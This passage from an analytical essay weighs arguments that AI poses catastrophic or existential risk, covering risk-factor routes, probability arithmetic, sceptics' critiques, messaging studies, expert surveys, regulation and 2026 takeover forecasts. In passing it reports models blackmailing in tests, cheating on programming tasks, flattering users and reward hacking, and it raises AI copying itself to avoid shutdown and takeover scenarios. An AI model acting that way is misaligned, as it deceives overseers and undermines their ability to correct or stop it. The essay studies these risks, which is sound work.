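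People also disagree about values. If humans were healthy, rich and safe but had no real say in how the world was run, some would call this an existential catastrophe and others a good outcome. The Sienickis accept that the answer depends partly on which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

### Making other catastrophes more likely

A disaster that people survive can still leave them less able to prevent a worse one. Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen develop this idea in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They take the term *existential risk factor* from the philosopher Toby Ord. It means something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, even if it isn't one itself. Ord's standard example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to use nuclear weapons or develop new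 biological ones.

They trace several ways in which AI could act as a risk factor:

- Rivalry over AI could raise tension between nuclear powers, take money and attention away from other dangers, and tempt developers to neglect safety.
- Recommendation systems on social media can spread false claims and deepen political divisions. In a pandemic, fewer people might then accept vaccines or quarantine, and a divided parliament might fail to pass the laws it needs.
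- AI could help attackers design germs, while the body that oversees the ban on biological weapons has very little money. They cite Ord's comparison of its annual budget, $1.4 million, with that of an average McDonald's restaurant, which is larger.
- Surveillance systems could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely.

Most of these routes require no more ability than AI already had in 2022. Conspiracy theories about vaccines spread widely online during the COVID-19 pandemic, which gives some support to the route involving false information.

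However, the danger a risk factor adds depends on the size of the risk it acts on. If the chance of an existential pandemic this century is 3%, and AI raises it by a tenth by spreading distrust, AI adds 0.3 percentage points. If the original chance is 0.01%, the same proportional increase adds only 0.001 percentage points. Someone who agrees with Vermeer that nuclear war would leave survivors will not think AI makes extinction much more likely by making nuclear war more likely. The argument still needs a reason to think some other danger could cause permanent harm.

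Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate the size of any of these effects. They also mostly set aside the ways AI could help, such as speeding up vaccine research or detecting cyberattacks, so their diagram of causes can't show whether AI raises or lowers the total risk. One route in the diagram starts with ordinary systems but ends in the classical case, a misaligned general AI that competing developers have built in a hurry.

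### Does it have to be existential?

A catastrophe does not have to be permanent to deserve much effort to prevent. A policy that cut the chance of 100 million deaths by one percentage point would save a million lives on average. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against a race to build general AI does not require the catastrophe to be permanent. They argue that their five routes to catastrophe rest on substantially different assumptions, so a reader who rejects one still has reason to worry about the rest.

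Many precautions are useful at every threshold. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the strongest greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics, which would all help whether or not AI was the cause. He opposes stopping AI development because it would mean giving up large and likely benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger.

Whether a catastrophe counts as existential matters more when money and attention are scarce. Richards and colleagues worry that a focus on extinction takes effort away from addressing surveillance, manipulation and lost jobs. They note that governments spend relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes, which could also end humanity, because other problems are more pressing. Someone who agrees with Parfit might put more money into seed vaults and remote shelters, which could save humanity's future but would do almost nothing for the first 100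 million victims. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would spend it on hospitals, secure power grids and vaccines.

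## Did dropping the assumption strengthen the case or dilute it?

Weakening a premise makes it more likely to be true, but strengthens the argument only if the conclusion stays the same. A witness who places a suspect somewhere in the city is less likely to be mistaken than one who places him inside the bank, but gives a jury much less reason to convict. Most arguments about AI risk since 2016 assume less capable AI than the classical case does, but many of them also reach a weaker conclusion, because the catastrophe they describe is one from which people could recover.

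### Adding routes or swapping them

Suppose someone gives the classical route to disaster a 5% chance and then learns of three more routes, each with a 2% chance. If all four are independent, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98³, or about 10.6%. If the new routes lead to disaster only when the classical route does too, the total stays at 5%, which is the lowest it can be.

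Giving up the classical route is a different case. The table uses the same invented numbers, with the added assumption that every classical disaster would be existential but only one in ten of the other disasters would be.

| Routes that someone believes in | Chance of any catastrophe | Chance of an existential one |
|---|---|---|
| Classical only | 5% | 5% |
| Classical plus three independent routes | 10.6% | 5.6% |
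| Classical plus three routes that occur only in the same worlds | 5% | 5% |
| Three independent routes, without the classical one | 5.9% | 0.6% |

If one person added three routes to the classical case and another replaced the classical case with them, both could say that AI might go wrong in many ways. But the second person's estimate of existential risk would be only about a ninth of the first's. Adamczewski's 2019 complaint that nobody could tell which argument people in the field were relying on therefore matters for estimating the risk.

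Real changes of mind are more complicated than the table shows, because one piece of evidence can make some routes to catastrophe more likely and others less likely. For example, gradual progress in AI makes a sudden takeover by one system less plausible, but it leaves more time for competition among many systems to cause damage.

The routes are also rarely independent. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) warns in a footnote that its arguments often don't describe separate scenarios or use separate evidence. For example, one argument is that AI will dominate people as a more capable species, and another is that people will hand over their decisions because AI makes better ones. Both fail if AI doesn't become extremely capable.

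Logan Zoellner, in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, counts overlapping arguments once. Zoellner starts from a prediction market's 13% chance of disaster and treats all the arguments together as one "bit" of evidence, which doubles the odds and raises the chance to 23% (Zoellner writes 30%). Ten independent arguments of the same strength would raise it past 99%, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the arguments are independent.

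Misuse and rogue AI are among the better candidates for independent pathways to catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that they differ both in how they work and in what they assume about ability. The argument about AI with the wrong goals typically assumes general AI or superintelligence, whereas a terrorist might need only a model that is good at chemistry. Even these two pathways aren't fully independent, since better models make both more likely.

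### Common ground with sceptics

The newer arguments can reach people who reject the classical case. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls superintelligence a speculative hypothesis and a distraction. But he accepts that AI threatens jobs and thinks it is concentrating computing power in a few unaccountable companies. Arguments about gradual disempowerment and seizures of power start from the same two observations.

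Doubts about superintelligence also settle less than they used to. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity might survive AI instead of how AI might destroy it. They consider four ways:

- Scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- Humanity bans research that would lead to it.
- Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
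- People reliably detect and disable any AI that has destructive goals.

A sceptic who relies on scientific barriers to prevent catastrophe needs them to block more than superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues argue that millions of human-level AIs might be enough to destroy humanity if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. They add that the barriers would also have to prevent misuse by terrorists.

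If each of the four ways had a 50% chance of working when the others had failed, humanity would fail to survive in 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of cases. To get the risk below 1%, each would need a chance of about 69%. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk. (They count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as failures to survive, which makes failure likelier.)

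Critics of the classical case use the same kind of arithmetic in the other direction, to show that a long chain of steps can be unlikely to hold even if each step is likely. People can describe the same future as a list of things that must all go wrong or as a list of safeguards that must all fail, but neither description gives the individual probabilities.

Another advantage of separate arguments is that a reader can reject one and keep the rest. Carlini, in *Machines of ruthless efficiency*, says many reasonable researchers find the extinction argument so much like science fiction that they also dismiss risks that sound nothing like it. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* recommends assuming as little as possible about where the danger will come from, because people who expect one detailed story may pay less attention to a danger that doesn't match it.

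### Would the same arguments apply to electricity?

An argument that assumes very little about AI may apply just as well to things other than AI. Grace and Young list the argument that AI will have very large effects, and that large effects bring large risks. They reply that electricity has very large effects too, but nobody considers power companies an existential risk. They also list the argument that AI might give some people the power to create a future that everyone else would hate, and object that this is true of anything that gives people power.

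*Against doom and pause AI* argues that AI is a roughly normal science, dangerous in the way that physics and biology are, though perhaps more so, and that ordinary precautions should therefore suit it better than a ban. But the essay concedes that AI has nothing equivalent to uranium or smallpox samples that governments could lock away. That is a large concession, because the scarcity of uranium and plutonium is a major reason most people have been unable to get nuclear weapons.

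An argument for AI risk can still be sound if it also applies to other technologies. The argument about misuse applies to biotechnology, and governments do restrict who may handle dangerous germs. But it can't show that AI deserves more concern than biotechnology. Gradual disempowerment is harder to dismiss as a general worry about technology, since no earlier invention could replace people in almost every job at once. That distinction, however, depends on assuming a great deal about what AI can do. Writers who assume less about AI therefore end up with arguments that are less specific to it.

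The arguments also call for different remedies. Cappelen and colleagues think people who hope for a ban should be ready to use AI accidents to win support for one. Those who rely on AI having acceptable goals should try to cooperate with AI systems and make them content to coexist with people, while those who rely on oversight should watch the systems closely. Restricting access to the best models protects against terrorists but helps anyone inside an AI company who wants to seize power. Some measures, though, such as better protection against model theft, help with several dangers.

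### Can anyone prove the stories wrong?

Critics of the case for AI risk have to choose which version of it to refute. Barnett (2023), in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, asked for the best single article arguing that the risk was above 10%. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.) He agreed that AIs would eventually be able to defeat humanity, but he disagreed with the usual arguments on a dozen other points, such as whether AIs would all cooperate against people and whether developers would get only one chance to align them.

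Two years later, Barnett and two co-founders of the AI company Mechanize criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They object that the book's theory makes predictions about future superintelligence but no testable ones about existing models. According to the theory, training gives AI strange drives that may stay hidden behind friendly behaviour. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. The cookies are consistent with a plot, but nobody should believe in one without other evidence.

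Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from existing models, including blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks, flattery and antisemitic outbursts. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all human vices and therefore poor evidence of alien drives. They also reject the book's comparison between training and evolution. Evolution can shape a brain only through genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly.

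Their last main objection is to the claim that developers must succeed on the first critical try. Microsoft is too powerful for most people to switch off but can't take over the world, and they expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can find and fix problems. OpenAI's models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and corrected it.

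Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that some dangers, such as skilled deception during training, can't appear until models are capable of them, so the lack of examples proves little. Readers also argued that AI doesn't need alien motives to be dangerous, because a human with superhuman power might also be a disaster.

The comment about human motives is the stronger reply, since many people in history have abused far less power. The cookie comparison also fits colleagues better than AI, because people trust colleagues after long experience of how they behave, and nobody has any experience of an AI that could defeat its overseers. For the same reason, Barnett et al.'s prediction that gradual correction will keep working has so far been tested only on systems that people could correct.

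They think the most plausible dangers are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and *reward hacking*, in which an AI earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Several of the newer arguments meet this standard better than the classical case does. For example, researchers have tested whether AI helps beginners with biology, and some results went against the misuse argument.

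Other newer arguments assume less capable AI but are almost as hard to test as the classical one. If workers' share of income doesn't fall, someone who believes in gradual disempowerment can still say the loss will come later. Critch's production web scenario ends in a disaster that no small experiment could reproduce.

If a believer turns to misuse whenever takeover looks doubtful, and to disempowerment whenever misuse does, no evidence will ever count against the claim that AI is dangerous, even though evidence could count against each argument on its own. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel noted that concerns about AI had grown more diverse over three years. He doubted that new evidence could fully explain the change in the community's views, because many of the influential arguments for gradual progress could have appeared a decade earlier.

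That doesn't make the newer arguments wrong, since people often find good reasons late. A fair way to use the list is to give each route its own probability and lower the total when the case for a route weakens. Zoellner prefers to ignore long lists, arguing that anyone could answer 100 reasons for fear with 100 reasons for hope. One reader replied that the arguments for survival are just as incomplete. If so, the right response is uncertainty, which gives little support to a very high or very low estimate.

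### Should people who fear extinction say so?

Some people who fear superintelligence talk in public about jobs or terrorism instead, because these sound more reasonable. Soares gives four reasons against this in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, which accompanies his book with Yudkowsky. Listeners tend to notice when someone is hiding their real concern. Politicians are readier to hear about extinction than activists assume. Measures against deepfakes or terrorists won't stop a company from building superintelligence. And there may not be time to start with easier topics and work up to extinction.

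Soares agrees that job losses and bioterrorism are real problems. He objects to people who bring them up as a substitute for what they believe, so his objection doesn't apply to someone who thinks misuse is the main danger. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the 2025 book, have also widened their own case. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a review, observes that they used to argue from a fairly sudden takeoff and now try to use a much broader framework, though the reviewer thinks they often slip back into the old one.

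Soares's evidence comes mostly from his own encounters. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner where a guest suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. An elected official answered that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. Soares and Yudkowsky also asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse their book, and five praised it strongly. Most elected officials declined to comment.

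A test with ordinary Americans points the other way. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 people sets of four messages about AI and asked which were most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. The 18 messages covered six themes. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about extinction came last.

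The two findings may both be right, since officials at a private dinner are a very different audience. Trippenbach and colleagues also measured which messages people preferred, not whether they signed anything. In focus groups, people who cared about their jobs seldom saw jobs as political. The most popular themes were everyday harms, which most of the newer arguments about catastrophe don't focus on either.

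Critics have long made the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

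The items about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which stayed higher than concern about extinction throughout. In one experiment, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of hypotheses, and the next experiment didn't reproduce it.

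*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the study as a refutation of the distraction claim, which goes a little too far. The experiments measured people's opinions just after they read a few headlines, but critics worry mainly about how governments and companies spend their time and money. Swoboda and colleagues examined that version of the claim and found no evidence that talk of existential risk had caused the surge of investment in AI. They think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both.

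*Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. It argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. By this rule, even a weak argument that AI could cause extinction deserves some attention, but the rule doesn't show how much, because it also applies to every other possible disaster.

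### What do experts disagree about?

Grace and Young report that the median member of various expert groups puts the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment between 0.4% and 5%. They add that nobody in these groups has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

In the 2025 survey *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about the reasoning behind P(doom) estimates. One broad group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a central step in the classical case, but 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many experts therefore seem to be concerned for reasons other than the full classical argument.

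The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes discussions among 22 people with very different views. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other, despite long discussions. The groups looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer, and one of the best they found was an evaluator discovering that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5% of the gap.

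For the next thousand years, however, the sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI at 30% and the worried group put it at 40%. Severe harm included extinction and a great fall in population or well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become powerful and how well people would adapt in the meantime. Assuming less about AI's ability can't settle that disagreement, although it can mean that some of the danger comes sooner.

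### What have governments acted on?

Recent rules mostly cover dangers developers can test for. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Neither the code nor California's SB 53 includes gradual disempowerment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is broader and sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and effects on society as a whole.

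Readers can accept the arguments in these documents without believing in superintelligence, which probably made agreement easier. Soares thinks such agreement may be worth little. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports, and he advised its drafters to say plainly that AI could cause extinction. They didn't, the legislature weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. One drafter concluded that a slightly milder bill might have passed, but Soares concluded that politicians had seen the bill as ordinary regulation of a promising industry, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports.

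California passed the milder SB 53 a year later, which supports the drafter's view of how to pass a law. SB 53 doesn't resolve Soares's objection, since a company could comply with it while building a superintelligence.

### Is the assumption still worth avoiding?

Writers dropped the assumption of superhuman ability partly because many people found it implausible. That reason weakened in 2026. In May, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that an unreleased OpenAI model had disproved a geometry conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was very quick to check but highly unlikely to turn up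 in a brute-force search.

In parts of mathematics, AI now does original work that the best mathematicians had failed to do for generations. El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that people had supplied every major new idea in AI design and that there was no sign of accelerating self-improvement. Less than a year later, METR found that AI was probably already speeding up research at Anthropic. AI doesn't yet have the superhuman competence that the classical case requires. Proofs are unusually easy to check, and the leading models still don't meet an employer's standard in ordinary office work.

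In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment from "very low" to "low". METR agreed with "low" in its October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but mainly because of the models' limited ability, not their training or safeguards. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If limited ability keeps the risk low, the risk should rise as the models improve, unless safeguards improve too.

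Paul Christiano, whose 2019 essay described how humanity could lose control without a single all-powerful AI, now expects superhuman AI very soon. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a series of lectures in Toronto that November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would run the world as humans do today, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit two months earlier. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes his statement at the time, in which he said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

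Christiano has also put the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview published the same week, he said that without a slowdown there is a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If a takeover would require such a system, the two figures imply that the system would take over about 30% of the time.

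These are one expert's estimates, and a year without a takeover would provide little evidence about them. Someone who gave a takeover a 10% chance would be only slightly more surprised by its absence than someone who gave it 0.1%. But whether the superintelligence arrives will be much better evidence, because Christiano's estimate of one in three is far from what most sceptics would say.

If Christiano is wrong about the timing, the newer arguments describe dangers that people may face for years before any superintelligence exists. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses one such danger, the risk that AI agents already in use inside four leading companies could go rogue.

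If he is right, the newer arguments still matter, but as parts of one problem. Highly capable AI would give terrorists better advice, widen the lead of a would-be dictator, speed up competition between firms and replace more workers, all at about the same time. The routes would then be much less independent than the 10.6% in the first calculation requires. Slowing the growth of AI's abilities would reduce the danger from all of them, but not the danger from models people can already download.
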